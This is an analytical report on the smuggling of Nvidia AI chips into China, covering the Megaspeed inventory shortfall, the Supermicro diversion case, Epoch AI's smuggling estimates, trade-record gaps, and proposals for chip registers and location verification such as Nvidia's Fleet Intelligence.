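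He also said that chips usually arrive inside computers that stay boxed for weeks or months, and that Megaspeed had blocked some of Nvidia's efforts to check them. According to Associated Press' *Jensen Huang Faced Bruising Questions Over Affairs, Chip Smuggling* (2026), he said Nvidia came to suspect that Megaspeed did not want Nvidia's staff to see every box. Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, then put Megaspeed on a list of companies Nvidia would not sell to. Engadget dates this to June 2025.

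So Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed five months before it announced that the chips were where they should be. Nvidia may have seen more boxes on later visits, and Huang testified that he learned of the ban only "sometime later". But an inspector who has been turned away from some of the boxes has not finished counting, and should say so in any public statement about the result. A refusal is also evidence. A company can have commercial reasons for keeping a supplier out of a warehouse, such as customers who want privacy, but Megaspeed had 50,000 chips in storage and could easily have ended the suspicion by letting Nvidia in.

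The ban did not stop the chips either, since customs data show Blackwells reaching Megaspeed five months later, in November 2025. Tom's Hardware's *Former Chinese gaming company with China govt ties accused of smuggling* points out that Nvidia sells most of its data centre GPUs through distributors and server makers. A shipment could have come from one of them, perhaps under an older order. Nvidia's sales ledger would therefore not list everything Megaspeed received, and an inspector would need the server makers' ledgers too.

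Teter had testified in private to two House committees the day before the Senate hearing. Lawmakers said afterwards that he had contradicted Huang and left them doubting how carefully Nvidia followed the law, according to KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026). Huang acknowledged that people had smuggled computers with Nvidia chips into China. He said Nvidia had no proof that Megaspeed was responsible but was still looking into it. Global Times' *Nvidia CEO says company's responsibility is to 'comply fully' with US policy* (2026) quotes his opening statement, in which he said "I want to get to the bottom of this" and mentioned Fleet Intelligence, new software meant to help detect smuggling.

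Nvidia was not a neutral inspector. It had sold the chips, directly or through partners, and if it had found diversion, it would have lost a large customer and drawn attention to its own controls. This conflict of interest doesn't show that the count of 86,000 is wrong. If anything, a seller with an interest in finding every chip would be expected to count generously, which makes the shortfall harder to dismiss.

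### What the governments have established

The United States opened its investigation in 2024, and the Justice Department later took over the criminal side. Singapore's police confirmed they were investigating possible breaches of local law. They detained Megaspeed's founder for questioning and then released her. In December 2025 Malaysia's trade ministry said there was no clear evidence of violations so far and invited anyone with credible information to come forward.

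On 23 November 2026 the US Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six linked companies to its Entity List, a trade blacklist. They now need a licence for American goods, which officials will refuse by default, according to Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026). The department cited a risk that advanced chips could reach unauthorised users. Fakti.bg's *Nvidia scandal widens* notes that a listing is a trade measure and does not prove a crime. Alibaba, whose Singapore subsidiary is one of the six, called that subsidiary's listing a mistake and said it had never diverted controlled chips. Megaspeed had said a week earlier that its business was lawful and complied with US export controls, according to The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026).

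An unexplained gap between chips imported and chips counted is good evidence of a risk, which is much easier to establish than a crime. Commerce could reasonably refuse to let more chips go to a company that can't show where the last ones went. A prosecutor would have to show that particular chips crossed a particular border, which requires serial numbers because the two totals don't identify individual chips.

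### A rack in Shanghai

Four days after the blacklisting, Bloomberg found a server rack at the Yangtze River Delta Project, a data centre in Shanghai. Its reporters had obtained filings that a Chinese lender, Shanghai Innovation Bank, submitted to regulators that month. Shanghai Shuoyao had borrowed 96 million yuan and pledged the rack as collateral, and the filing gave its serial number. When the reporters typed the number into a public warranty database, it returned the manufacturer, Taiwan's Gigabyte Technology, and a model name that matches a GB300 NVL72. That model uses Blackwell chips, which have never been legal to ship to China without a US licence.

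This is a check from floor to list, although the reporters worked from a loan document and did not have to visit the building. They asked Gigabyte who first bought the rack, but Gigabyte declined to answer, citing company policy. Bloomberg has no evidence that Megaspeed diverted hardware to the site.

Shanghai Shuoyao says it is one of Megaspeed's service providers, a relationship "limited to ordinary commercial cooperation". In 2024 Megaspeed showed investors a rendering of the Shanghai project, describing it as its largest data centre but not naming the country. Alice Huang has ties to several companies that invested in the project. These links give investigators a reason to ask whether the rack came through Megaspeed, but they don't establish whether it did.

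An investigator with legal powers could learn more by also looking for the serial number in suppliers' records of shipments to Megaspeed and in Nvidia's catalogue of what it found at the company.

- If the number is in neither, the rack probably reached Shanghai through someone else, and it says nothing about the 50,000.
- If suppliers shipped the rack to Megaspeed but Nvidia never catalogued it, the rack belongs to the gap, and at least 72 of the missing chips went to China.
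- If it is in both, somebody moved the rack after Nvidia had counted it. The gap would then be larger than 50,000, and the count of 86,000 would be out of date.

The third possibility shows that a count applies only to the day it was made. It also depends on Nvidia having recorded serial numbers during its visits, which a catalogue of "servers and racks equivalent to" some number of GPUs might not include.

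One rack is 0.14% of the gap. The filings also list a GB200 server and 32 servers with Nvidia's older H200 chips, but the documents for the H200 servers give no serial numbers, so nobody can trace them in the same way. Somebody borrowed money against all of this hardware. The site may hold far more (local media say its design allows for 800,000 servers) or very little else. The loan filings can't be used to estimate how much, because borrowers, not inspectors, chose what went into them.

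A customs entry in the same report shows how export records can fail. In May 2025, a shipment worth $11 million flew from Malaysia to Shanghai, addressed to Shanghai Kezhan, another company at the site. The goods were listed as "storage chassis" (housings for data storage equipment), but the product code was for computing servers and the price was $264,108 per unit. If these were eight-chip servers, the shipment held roughly 330 GPUs at about $33,000 each, very close to the average for Megaspeed's imports. Again, nothing shows that the goods came from Megaspeed.

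An investigator who searched Malaysia's export records for GPUs or Nvidia's name would have missed this shipment, but a search for computing equipment with an implausible price might have found it. Exporters fill in the entries that investigators would use to tell diversion from storage, and a smuggler has a strong reason to misdescribe the goods. Finding no suspicious exports is therefore weak evidence that the missing chips stayed in Malaysia, and opening the boxes would provide much stronger evidence.

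### If every one of the 86,000 had been in place

Suppose Megaspeed had declared the 86,000 GPUs that Nvidia catalogued, and an inspector had drawn 299 of them at random and found them all. The inspector could say with 95% confidence that fewer than 860 were missing from the list. Adding the gap gives an upper bound of

860 + 50,000 = 50,860

unaccounted chips. Checking all 86,000 and finding each one would remove the 860 and leave the 50,000. It would not even make 50,000 a true maximum, because Bloomberg's import figure is a minimum.

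A perfect inspection would have established that none of the 86,000 chips had gone to China by the day of the visit. The result would have been the same whether the other 50,000 were in a Malaysian warehouse, in a data centre nobody had visited, or in Shanghai, or were partly an error in the customs data. In any of these cases, Nvidia could still have said accurately that every chip it inspected was where it was supposed to be.

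## Estimating how many chips escaped the records

Megaspeed's missing chips are part of a much larger estimate. In April 2026 the research group Epoch AI estimated how much computing power smugglers had moved into China by the end of 2025. Its median estimate is 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is about 3% of the world's stock and roughly a third of China's. The estimate covers only hardware that physically entered China, not computing power that Chinese customers rent abroad.

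The top of that interval is more than five times the bottom, mainly because nobody has measured what share of smuggling is discovered. Epoch AI estimates the total in two ways, one starting from reports of diversion and the other from the Chinese resale market, since every smuggled chip has to leave its approved supply chain and then reach a buyer in China.

### From alleged cases to a total

The diversion calculation starts with twelve cases from 2024 and 2025, drawn from indictments and press investigations. Together they involve about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. Nearly nine-tenths of that computing power comes from two cases, servers made by the US company Supermicro (141,000 H100-equivalents) and Megaspeed's shortfall (111,000). The largest of the other ten involves 10,000 H100-equivalents, and the smallest involves a college student with six chips.

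Epoch AI excludes smuggling attempts that are known to have failed, which can greatly reduce the number of chips it counts in a case. Alan Hao Hsu, a Texas businessman, pleaded guilty to smuggling $160 million worth of Nvidia chips, according to KEDT's *Houston-area man pleads guilty to smuggling $160 million high-powered chips to China* (2025). Prosecutors said they had stopped about $100 million worth from going overseas. Epoch AI counts only the 1,776 chips that, according to the plea deal, probably reached China. The remaining $60 million is about $34,000 per chip, a normal price, so the two accounts are consistent.

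Some of the reports will be wrong or exaggerated. The model applies a general discount, with a median of 80% for the accuracy of the reporting, and then treats the two big cases separately. It assumes that between half and all of the Supermicro servers reached China, and between none and all of Megaspeed's 50,000 missing chips. With the middle of each range, the calculation is

(0.75 × 141,000 + 0.5 × 111,000 + 30,000) × 0.8 ≈ 153,000

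The estimate starts with the number of smuggled H100-equivalents that have been discovered and did reach China. Dividing that number by the detection rate, the share of all smuggled computing power that has been discovered, gives the total smuggled.

| Assumed detection rate | Total smuggled (H100-equivalents) |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1,530,000 |
| 25% | 612,000 |
| 33% | 464,000 |
| 60% | 255,000 |
| 80% | 191,000 |

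Epoch AI's simulation, which varies all the inputs at once, produces a median of 530,000 and a 90% interval from 180,000 to 1.6 million. Changing the detection rate alone moves the estimates in the table across almost all of that interval.

Epoch AI publishes two different ranges for this rate and doesn't explain the difference. The main text gives a 90% interval of 10% to 80% with a median of 25%, while a footnote gives 10% to 60% with a median of 24.5%. The 80% figure appears again in the conclusion. The choice of range hardly affects the median, but it changes the lowest total in the table from 191,000 to 255,000.

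Epoch AI based its detection rate on other crimes, using evidence that about 25% of tax evasion and 33% of corporate fraud is detected. It considers these better comparisons than drug smuggling, because catching a repeat offender also exposes earlier deals. That is a good reason to expect a high rate for smugglers who are eventually caught, but it is little evidence about those who never are. Tax authorities can also estimate how much evasion they miss by auditing random taxpayers in depth. Nobody can do the same for smuggling because, as with the incomplete inventory, there is no full list to sample from.

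A borrowed rate also makes the total very sensitive to the latest big case. At 25%, every H100-equivalent that survives the discounts adds four to the total. Prosecutors unsealed the Supermicro indictment about six weeks before the estimate appeared. If the indictment had still been sealed, the calculation above would have given about 274,000 instead of 612,000, even though the amount of smuggling was the same. An analyst who took the rate from tax evasion would have had no reason to adjust that rate.

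### Counting the sellers

The resale calculation multiplies the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each one handles. Selling export-controlled chips is legal within China, so sellers can advertise and journalists can find them. In 2024 The Wall Street Journal reported more than 70 distributors and spoke to 25 of them. The New York Times found nearly 100 shops that claimed to have the chips and spoke to 11. One seller told the newspaper that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time, and another described a single order of 2,000.

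For 2024, Epoch AI assumes between 38 and 150 sellers, each handling between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year. With middle values of 75 sellers and 1,600 chips per seller, the total would be 120,000 chips. Some companies smuggle chips without a reseller, so Epoch AI assumes that about 82% of chips pass through the visible market. Dividing 120,000 by 0.82 gives about 146,000 chips for the year.

For 2025, the estimated range of sellers widens to 20 to 200 because fewer journalists counted them. The model also allows for much larger sellers between April and July, when the United States restricted exports of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for China under earlier rules. The Financial Times had reported that one reseller, Gate of the Era, sold about $400 million of hardware in that period.

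The seller count matters less than it seems to, because the range for each seller's volume is so wide. Some of the shops journalists counted may have had no stock, and a chip that one dealer sells to another can be counted twice. These errors would make the total too high, while leaving out sellers who deal only with people they know would make it too low. The median estimate for resale is 700,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval from 230,000 to 2.3 million.

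### Why the blended range is narrower

Epoch AI combines the two calculations by drawing a simulated total from each and averaging them, many times over, with more weight on diversion because indictments give specific quantities. The resulting headline interval is 290,000 to 1.6 million chips, with a lower bound above that of either calculation alone.

Averaging narrows a range because two extreme values seldom turn up together. One die rolls a 1 one time in 6, but two dice average 1 only one time in 36. Averaging also raises the median here, because both distributions have a long tail of very high values and a single high draw pulls the average up sharply. The blended median is therefore 660,000, although the midpoint between 530,000 and 700,000 is only 615,000 and the diversion side has more weight.

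The narrower range is justified if the two calculations have unrelated errors, because averaging the totals partly cancels them. It is harder to justify if one calculation may simply be wrong. An analyst could then pick one of the two totals at random in each round of the simulation instead of averaging them. The lower end of the range would fall between 180,000 and 230,000, and the upper end between 1.6 and 2.3 million.

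The two sides share some evidence. Five of the twelve diversion cases also appear in the resale table, although these five are small. Epoch AI can't tell how many of the servers the Financial Times found on sale in 2025 were the same Supermicro servers that prosecutors later described. Both sides also rely heavily on what journalists uncovered. As with overlapping completeness checks, the shared evidence makes agreement between the two sides less informative, and 290,000 is probably too high for the lower end.

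### Three estimates that share their data

Two earlier estimates were lower but well within the same range. In a working paper for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist (2025) estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. CNAS describes this as an extrapolation from known cases and warns against reading it as a sum of confirmed ones. If the median is about right, smuggled chips provided around 10% of the computing power China acquired that year for training AI.

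Aqib Zakaria, an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk, extended the estimate to 2025 and put the two-year total at 452,000 H100-equivalents, with a range of 194,000 to 1.3 million. He took the 2024 figure from CNAS, so the two estimates are not independent. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* converts chips into H100-equivalents using Epoch AI's method, which divides a chip's peak speed in 8-bit calculations by that of an H100.

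Epoch AI's resale calculation in turn takes its number of sellers for 2024 and most of its range for their volume from CNAS. The three organisations' totals therefore all depend partly on the same assumptions about sellers in 2024, so their similarity doesn't show that three separate measurements agree.

The diversion calculation could confirm the other estimates because it starts from indictments and missing shipments instead of shops. Its median of 530,000 is fairly close to Zakaria's 452,000. But in the table above, the result ranges from 191,000 to 1.53 million depending on the detection rate, so the agreement is only as reliable as the comparison with tax evasion.

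The remaining difference between the estimates comes partly from assumptions about which models were smuggled. Over the two years, Epoch AI's median is 466,000 chips, 23% more than the 378,000 it gets by combining the CNAS and ChinaTalk figures. Measured in H100-equivalents, the difference is 47%, because Epoch AI assumes smugglers moved more of the newer models, with roughly equal numbers of Blackwells and older chips in 2025. An inspector who knew exactly how many chips were missing could still badly misjudge their computing power.

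### Purchases too large for the buyer's premises

The largest case in the database also shows how an inspector might catch a false buyer without tracking any chips. In March 2026 the US government charged three people linked to Supermicro: Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder and board member; Ruei-Tsang Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei Sun, a broker. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, they used a Southeast Asian firm, which prosecutors call Company-1, as a front for customers in China.

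The Justice Department alleges that Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion of servers between 2024 and 2025, and that at least $510 million of them, about a fifth, were diverted to China between late April and mid-May 2025. Prosecutors have not given a figure for how much of the rest went to China. Epoch AI assumes that at least half of the total did, because the indictment also alleges that most of the servers went there and that Company-1 "did not have the capacity to store or use" what it was buying.

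That allegation involves comparing a customer's purchases with its premises. Epoch AI converts $2.5 billion into about 80,000 chips, enough to fill 10,000 eight-chip servers. Koopmanschap and Barten's figure of 10 megawatts for 10,000 H100-equivalents suggests that running them all would take roughly 140 megawatts, or somewhat less because newer chips do more work per watt. A supplier or inspector could ask such a customer where it had leased that much capacity.

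Supermicro's compliance staff put holds on shipments and started audits as the orders grew, according to Nonpro Archive's *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), a summary of the indictment. Prosecutors allege that Liaw and Chang worked to get the holds lifted, and that Chang arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases to make Company-1's data centres look big enough. Anyone making this comparison should therefore get the lease from the landlord. Adding up purchases from all suppliers would also help, since a buyer could show the same lease to several of them.

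Even if the leases are honest, this check misses any diversion by a buyer whose purchases fit within its data-centre capacity. A firm with a real 140-megawatt data centre could leave it empty, send every server to China and still pass. A shortage of space can also be innocent, as it may have been at Megaspeed. The next step would be to inspect the stored servers, but prosecutors say the defendants in this case had prepared for such an inspection.

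The U.S. Department of Justice alleges that they set out thousands of dummy servers, which looked real but did not work, for an audit by the manufacturer in August 2025. Before a later inspection by the Commerce Department, Sun and another broker allegedly used a hair dryer to move labels and serial number stickers onto the dummies and their boxes. If every dummy carries a genuine serial number, an inspector who only reads labels will find every server on the list, however large the sample, but switching on a few of the dummies would expose the fraud.

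In October 2026 Sun pleaded guilty to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to smuggle goods, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. Liaw pleaded not guilty, and Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China* gave 2 November as his trial date and described Chang as a fugitive. Supermicro is not a defendant. Sun's plea establishes that he took part in a conspiracy, but not how much of the $2.5 billion reached China or what Liaw and Chang did.

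### What trade records show

Governments record every declared shipment, but the product codes in customs data are too broad to make it a better basis for a total than court cases. According to World Trade Atlas, the codes cannot separate AI accelerators from ordinary chips and PCs, and a rise in the value of trade can reflect higher prices as well as larger quantities.

Taiwan's exports of computer systems to Malaysia reached $1.87 billion in March 2025, up from $402 million a year earlier and $3.4 million in March 2023, according to Tom's Hardware. Legitimate demand could explain much of the rise, since Malaysia was building data centres and buyers were rushing to beat the US permit system due that May. The figures would also be consistent with smugglers using Malaysia as a transit point.

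Exporters can also lie about the goods. Prosecutors said Hsu's shipments went out under descriptions such as "adapter modules", according to KEDT. In June 2026, Malaysian customs officers at Kuala Lumpur airport seized 72 servers with AI chips, worth $13 million, that had been declared as computer components and were meant for re-export to another Asian country, according to OECD's *Malaysia Seizes $13M in Smuggled AI Chips at Kuala Lumpur Airport* (2026).

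Comparing both countries' records avoids some of this problem. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* summarises an analysis from September 2026 in which China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The Chinese importer has much less reason than the exporter to hide what a shipment contains, since trading in the chips is legal in China.

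Epoch AI calls the difference consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. At $31,000 per chip, $3.2 billion would be about 100,000 chips. But some of the servers may contain chips that need no licence, and two countries can record the same trade differently for ordinary reasons. For example, China might record a server assembled in Malaysia as coming from there, even if it arrived through a third country. The comparison also misses shipments falsely described at both ends, so the amount smuggled could be higher or lower than the gap.

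C4ADS looked for individual transactions instead. In a September 2026 report, it identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia GPUs, worth about $13.4 million in total, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. It also found, in Chinese government records, that universities and research institutions had bought at least 56 restricted chips for $1.7 million between July 2025 and January 2026. The sellers had bundled these chips into much larger contracts.

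At the universities' price of about $30,000 per chip, the 50 shipments would have contained roughly 440 chips, less than a thousandth of Epoch AI's median of 466,000. The shipments were worth about as much as the single seizure in Kuala Lumpur. The C4ADS and Epoch AI figures are compatible because C4ADS counted only chips named in the available documents, which omits any described only as, for example, "computer components", and its procurement records cover about six months. C4ADS says its findings "almost certainly understate" the true volume. As long as it identified the goods correctly, its count is a minimum. The count is good evidence that restricted chips reach China by these routes, but it gives almost no indication of how many do.

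### From a national estimate to one owner's list

Suppose China joined an AI agreement and declared all its accelerators as of the end of 2025. Epoch AI describes the nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents in alleged smuggling cases as about a quarter of what China imported legally or made itself, so the legal stock would be around 1.2 million. Adding the interval for smuggled chips gives a national total of 1.5 to 2.8 million.

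If China declared 1.2 million, inspectors would have good reason to think the list left out the smuggled chips. If it declared 1.5 million, the list could be complete or could omit another 1.3 million, about as much computing power as the entire legal stock. Inspectors can therefore use the estimate to show that a national declaration is too low, but not to confirm that one is complete.

Counting the world's chips more carefully would not easily narrow this down. In April 2026 Epoch AI found that it had failed to subtract Oracle's Nvidia chips properly from a category for other owners. According to Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026), this had inflated the world total by around a million H100-equivalents, or about 5%. The error was larger than the median estimate of all the chips smuggled into China, which is the gap someone would be looking for if they subtracted known holdings from world production.

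Smuggled chips and undeclared chips are different groups. A Chinese company could buy smuggled chips and declare them all to an AI inspectorate, particularly if the agreement offered an amnesty, while another could buy its chips legally and hide them. Smuggling may also leave errors in the records of the country the chips came from. If a Malaysian buyer still lists servers that have gone to China, inspectors can catch this by checking a random sample of its list, even if the new owner never declares them.

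The national estimate can't show how many smuggled chips a particular company has. Smuggled chips make up about a third of China's computing power on the median estimate. If the same share applied to a Chinese company that declares 50,000 H100-equivalents, it would have another 25,000, but it may have none while a competitor has 100,000. A hidden cluster of 10,000 would be less than 1% of the width of Epoch AI's interval, so the national estimate would look the same with or without it.

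## Registers and location reports that follow each chip

A chip register is a list of individual chips that starts at the factory and is updated whenever a chip changes hands or moves. A register could at least show who last had a smuggled chip, while a national estimate can't show which company holds it. If an owner leaves a chip out of a declaration, the register still lists it, and somebody has to explain where it is.

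Take the earlier owner who declares 10,000 accelerators and keeps another 2,000 in an undeclared building. A register with sales of 12,000 chips to this owner gives the inspector a difference to ask about before visiting anything. If the owner then claims that all 12,000 are in the declared building, each random draw from the register has a one-in-six chance of landing on a chip that isn't there. Seventeen draws are enough for a detection probability of about 95%:

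1 − (5/6)^17 ≈ 0.95

The owner might instead have bought the 2,000 chips through a shell company, in which case they would be in the register under that company's name and address. An inspector drawing at random from a register of 1,000,000 chips would need about 1,500 draws for a 95% chance of picking one of them, but a visit to the shell company would reveal the problem almost immediately. So it makes sense to check a few chips at every holder, including unfamiliar ones.

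A complete register of this kind is a chain of custody, an unbroken record of who held each chip and where, from manufacture to destruction. Because it tracks each chip wherever it goes, it can help inspectors find both hidden data centres and chips scattered across ordinary buildings. Satellite images, which Baker and colleagues consider a less robust supplement, are of little use for finding scattered chips.

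Similar ideas came earlier. Researchers at CNAS proposed a chip registry to help the US government catch smugglers. Shavit's sampling scheme and Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* also call for monitoring the chip supply chain.

### The entries a register needs

| Event | Entry | Evidence from someone other than the holder |
|---|---|---|
| Production | An identifier for every working chip | Records of memory and packaging suppliers |
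| Sale or transfer | Seller, buyer and date | The other party's report, payment records |
| Installation | Building and rack | Delivery records, a location report from the chip |
| Repair | The chip removed and its replacement | The manufacturer's warranty records |
| Destruction | Identifier and method | A witness, or the remains of the chip |
| Random check | What the inspector found | The inspector's own reading |

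The identifier has to belong to the chip, not the server around it. Replacing a faulty GPU doesn't change the server's serial number, so a register of servers would not show the swap. If someone then repairs the faulty GPU, there is one more working chip than the register accounts for.

A chip is most likely to be lost track of when it changes hands. Jensen Huang told senators in December 2026 that smuggled chips had come "from our customers' customers' customer", according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). He blamed a supply chain too complicated to track. If every seller and every buyer had to report each transfer separately, a false or missing report by one of them would not match the other's. A dishonest buyer and seller could still file matching false reports, but the chip would remain in the register under one of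 their names. A register would also have identified the first buyer of the rack that reporters traced to Shanghai by its serial number. The rack's manufacturer declined to identify that buyer.

### A ledger with 40,000 chips unexplained

The entries add up to a ledger. The numbers here are invented.

| | Chips |
|---|---|
| Made | 1,000,000 |
| Located at a known holder | 940,000 |
| Proven destroyed | 20,000 |
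| Unexplained | 40,000 |

A register that accounts for 96% of all chips would still miss 40,000, enough for ten clusters of 4,000. Clusters of that size matter because Baker and colleagues are concerned with computing on the scale of thousands of chips. To leave too few chips for even one such cluster, the register would have to account for more than 99.6% of production.

The count of 940,000 located chips is also somewhat uncertain, because inspectors have not seen all of them. If they draw 299 at random and find every one, they can say with 95% confidence that fewer than 9,400 are missing, which raises the largest possible shortfall to 49,400. Drawing about 700 and finding them all would lower the 9,400 to below 4,000, and would take little work compared with finding 40,000 chips.

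A register makes that search easier than it was for Megaspeed, where investigators could only subtract one total from another. It lists an identifier, a model and a last known holder for each of the 40,000 unexplained chips, so inspectors can sort them. They might find that 25,000 have an entry from the past three months and are probably in transit, in boxes or with a repair firm. Inspectors would do better to start with the other 15,000, which have had no entry for a year.

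Inspectors can also sort missing chips by holder. If one company with 60,000 chips can't account for 38,000 of them, inspectors know whom to visit. The same shortfall spread over 400 companies, each missing about 100 chips, looks more like poor record-keeping. But a single buyer could also have collected 100 chips from each company, so inspectors should check whether the missing chips are mostly of one recent model or passed through the same broker. Poor record-keeping would probably affect old and new chips alike.

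None of this proves concealment. An agreement could avoid the need for proof by making it a breach to fail to account for a chip. Baker and colleagues observe that inspectors could presume a substantive violation when a party refuses to cooperate, as in nuclear non-proliferation, and that rules could define the refusal as a procedural violation. Treating every lost chip as a breach would punish careless owners along with dishonest ones. A tolerance of, say, 0.5% per owner would avoid that, but an owner of 1,000,000 chips could then lose 5,000 without explanation. Capping the tolerance at a fixed number of chips would be safer.

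### How total production could be checked

A chip from an unmonitored factory never enters the register, not even as an unexplained number. In that case, the register only moves the coverage gap from the owner's declaration to the producer's. One way to look for unrecorded production is to count the parts used to make chips.

Advanced accelerators need stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which sit beside the processor and supply it with data. Joining the processor and the stacks requires a specialised step called advanced packaging. Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs, for example, have eight stacks each. Suppose that the register contains 1,000,000 chips of this kind and that memory makers delivered 8.4 million suitable stacks. Factories could have assembled at most

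8,400,000 / 8 = 1,050,000

chips. If the packaging plants processed 68,000 wafers with room for 15 chips on each, the limit from packaging is

68,000 × 15 = 1,020,000

The lower limit applies, since a chip needs both. Up to 20,000 chips could therefore be missing from the register altogether. Adding the 40,000 that can't be explained from the register gives a total of up to 60,000. The true number is probably lower, because some stacks fail, some wafers yield fewer good chips, and some parts are still in stock.

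This limit depends on the mix of chips. If some designs use six stacks instead of eight, the same memory could supply up to 1,400,000 accelerators, so inspectors need to know which designs the parts went into. The limit also depends on suppliers reporting honest figures. A government with its own memory plants and packaging lines could hide all the stages together, and comparing the figures would then reveal nothing. Chips without high-bandwidth memory would also escape the memory count, though they would be slower for many AI tasks.

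### How owners could get round the register

The largest gap at first is chips sold before the register began, which Koopmanschap and Barten estimate at about 4.5 million. Manufacturers' sales records would cover some of these. An amnesty might bring in more, since owners of smuggled chips have no reason to register them if that leads to prosecution. The rest would stay unregistered until they wore out or became too slow to matter.

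A company can hide registered chips by falsely reporting them as scrapped or lost. Suppose that 2% of its 100,000 chips actually fail each year and it reports 3%. It can move 1,000 working chips a year to another site, and in four years it has a cluster of 4,000. This is why the ledger counts only chips proven destroyed. If owners had to return dead chips to be identified and crushed, a company that filed a false report would have no dead chip to return. Inspectors could also compare an owner's failure rate with the manufacturer's rate for the same model, though a difference as small as one percentage point may just mean that a building runs hot.

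An owner can also move the real chip and leave a copy of its identifier behind, as the defendants in the Supermicro case allegedly did with stickers on dummy servers. The usual safeguard is a secret cryptographic key inside each chip. The inspector sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with its key, and the inspector checks the signature against the register. A dummy with the right sticker can't produce the signature. Using a copied key in two places at once would reveal the duplicate, so an owner would keep the hidden chip offline. Inspectors therefore need to test the chip in the rack. Baker and colleagues still see severe security problems with features built into chips, including suppliers that a verifier can't trust. For example, a manufacturer working with a dishonest government could give two chips the same key.

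Most registers would exempt small owners, since tracking every university laboratory is a lot of work for little gain. But if the exemption covered anyone with fewer than 100 chips, 40 shell companies with 99 chips each could hold 3,960. The exemption would be less risky if it applied only to inspections and regular reports, and sellers still had to register every sale. Inspectors would then see 40 new companies buying 99 chips each, which is suspicious enough to justify a few visits.

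### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

No government runs a register like this. The closest thing in use is Fleet Intelligence, Nvidia software that reports the identity and location of the chips on which customers install it. On 30 November 2026, three days before Huang's Senate hearing, Nvidia announced that it would require the tool for neoclouds (companies that specialise in renting out AI computing power) outside the United States. Nvidia said this was meant to let customers verify the identity and location of their products when the Commerce Department audits them. It also said that it would keep checking customers' sites after shipment.

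The software consists of an agent, which is a program that runs on the customer's servers, and a cloud service that Nvidia operates. The agent sends data to the service, where the customer sees it on a dashboard. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) describes the agent as open source and read-only. The agent supports the Hopper generation (which includes the H100), Blackwell and Vera Rubin. It can also confirm cryptographically that a Blackwell or Vera Rubin chip is genuine, but for Hopper chips an auditor has to rely more on what the owner's servers report. Jacobs writes in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* that the dashboard can show a customer's whole fleet, a single site or an individual server.

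Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* says Nvidia developed a method to locate its chips using telemetry (the operating data that chips send out) and network delays. But according to TecnoAndroid, Nvidia has not said which method it will use in audits or when the requirement takes effect.

The principle behind a delay measurement is simple. A server in a known place sends a random number to the chip, the chip signs it and sends it back, and the server times the exchange. Signals in optical fibre travel at about 200,000 kilometres a second, so a round trip of t seconds limits the chip's distance to

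200,000 × t / 2 kilometres

If a server in Singapore gets a signed reply within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away by fibre. Even at the speed of light in a vacuum, the limit would be 1,500 kilometres. The chip could be in Malaysia but not in Shanghai, which is about 3,800 kilometres away. If the reply takes 60 milliseconds, the chip may be in Shanghai, or it may be in Malaysia behind a slow connection. The method can therefore confirm that a chip is within a certain distance, but can't prove that it is farther away. It also gives little information about which building the chip is in, so an owner could pass the test while running a hidden cluster across the street.

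### What the tool leaves out

Nvidia says the tool covers "over 100,000" data centre GPUs. That is fewer than Megaspeed alone imported, and about 0.5% of Koopmanschap and Barten's estimate of 20.2 million AI chips from all manufacturers. Trading Center's *Azioni Nvidia, controlli obbligatori per i neocloud esteri* points out that Nvidia has not published how many GPUs the requirement applies to, so nobody outside the company can work out what share of them the tool covers. The requirement leaves out foreign buyers that aren't neoclouds, which could include telecoms companies, universities and government agencies.

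Even if every chip were nominally covered, the reports could be incomplete. Suppose a neocloud buys 10,000 GPUs, installs the agent on 8,000 and sends the other 2,000 to China. The dashboard would show all 8,000 in the right building and give no sign of the other 2,000, because a chip without the agent produces no report and no error message. An auditor who starts from the dashboard would still be sampling from a list the owner controls.

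The auditor needs a separate list of the chips that should report. With all 10,000 identifiers, the auditor can remove the 8,000 that reported and ask about the other 2,000. Nvidia knows which chips it has had made, but not necessarily who holds those that other companies resold. Even without the holders' names, a list of the chips that did not report would show how many the resellers need to account for.

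Chips also stop reporting for ordinary reasons, most obviously because they are in storage. Tom's Hardware quoted Huang as saying of Megaspeed that Nvidia had "studied all their deployments of our GPUs and counted every one". A count of deployed GPUs leaves out those in boxes, and software that needs a running server misses them too. Some owners also keep sensitive servers off the internet. If 5% of honestly held chips were not reporting at any given time, a register of 1,000,000 would have 50,000 such chips, more than the unexplained remainder in the ledger above.

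Location reports would let inspectors concentrate on the 2,000 chips that haven't reported, instead of spending most of a visit on the 8,000 that have. If the neocloud says the 2,000 are in a warehouse, an inspector can pick 50 at random and have someone unbox them and connect them to power. If at least 120 of the 2,000 (6%) were missing, the chance of picking at least one missing chip would be about 95%. Finding all 50 would therefore be strong evidence that fewer than 120 are missing.

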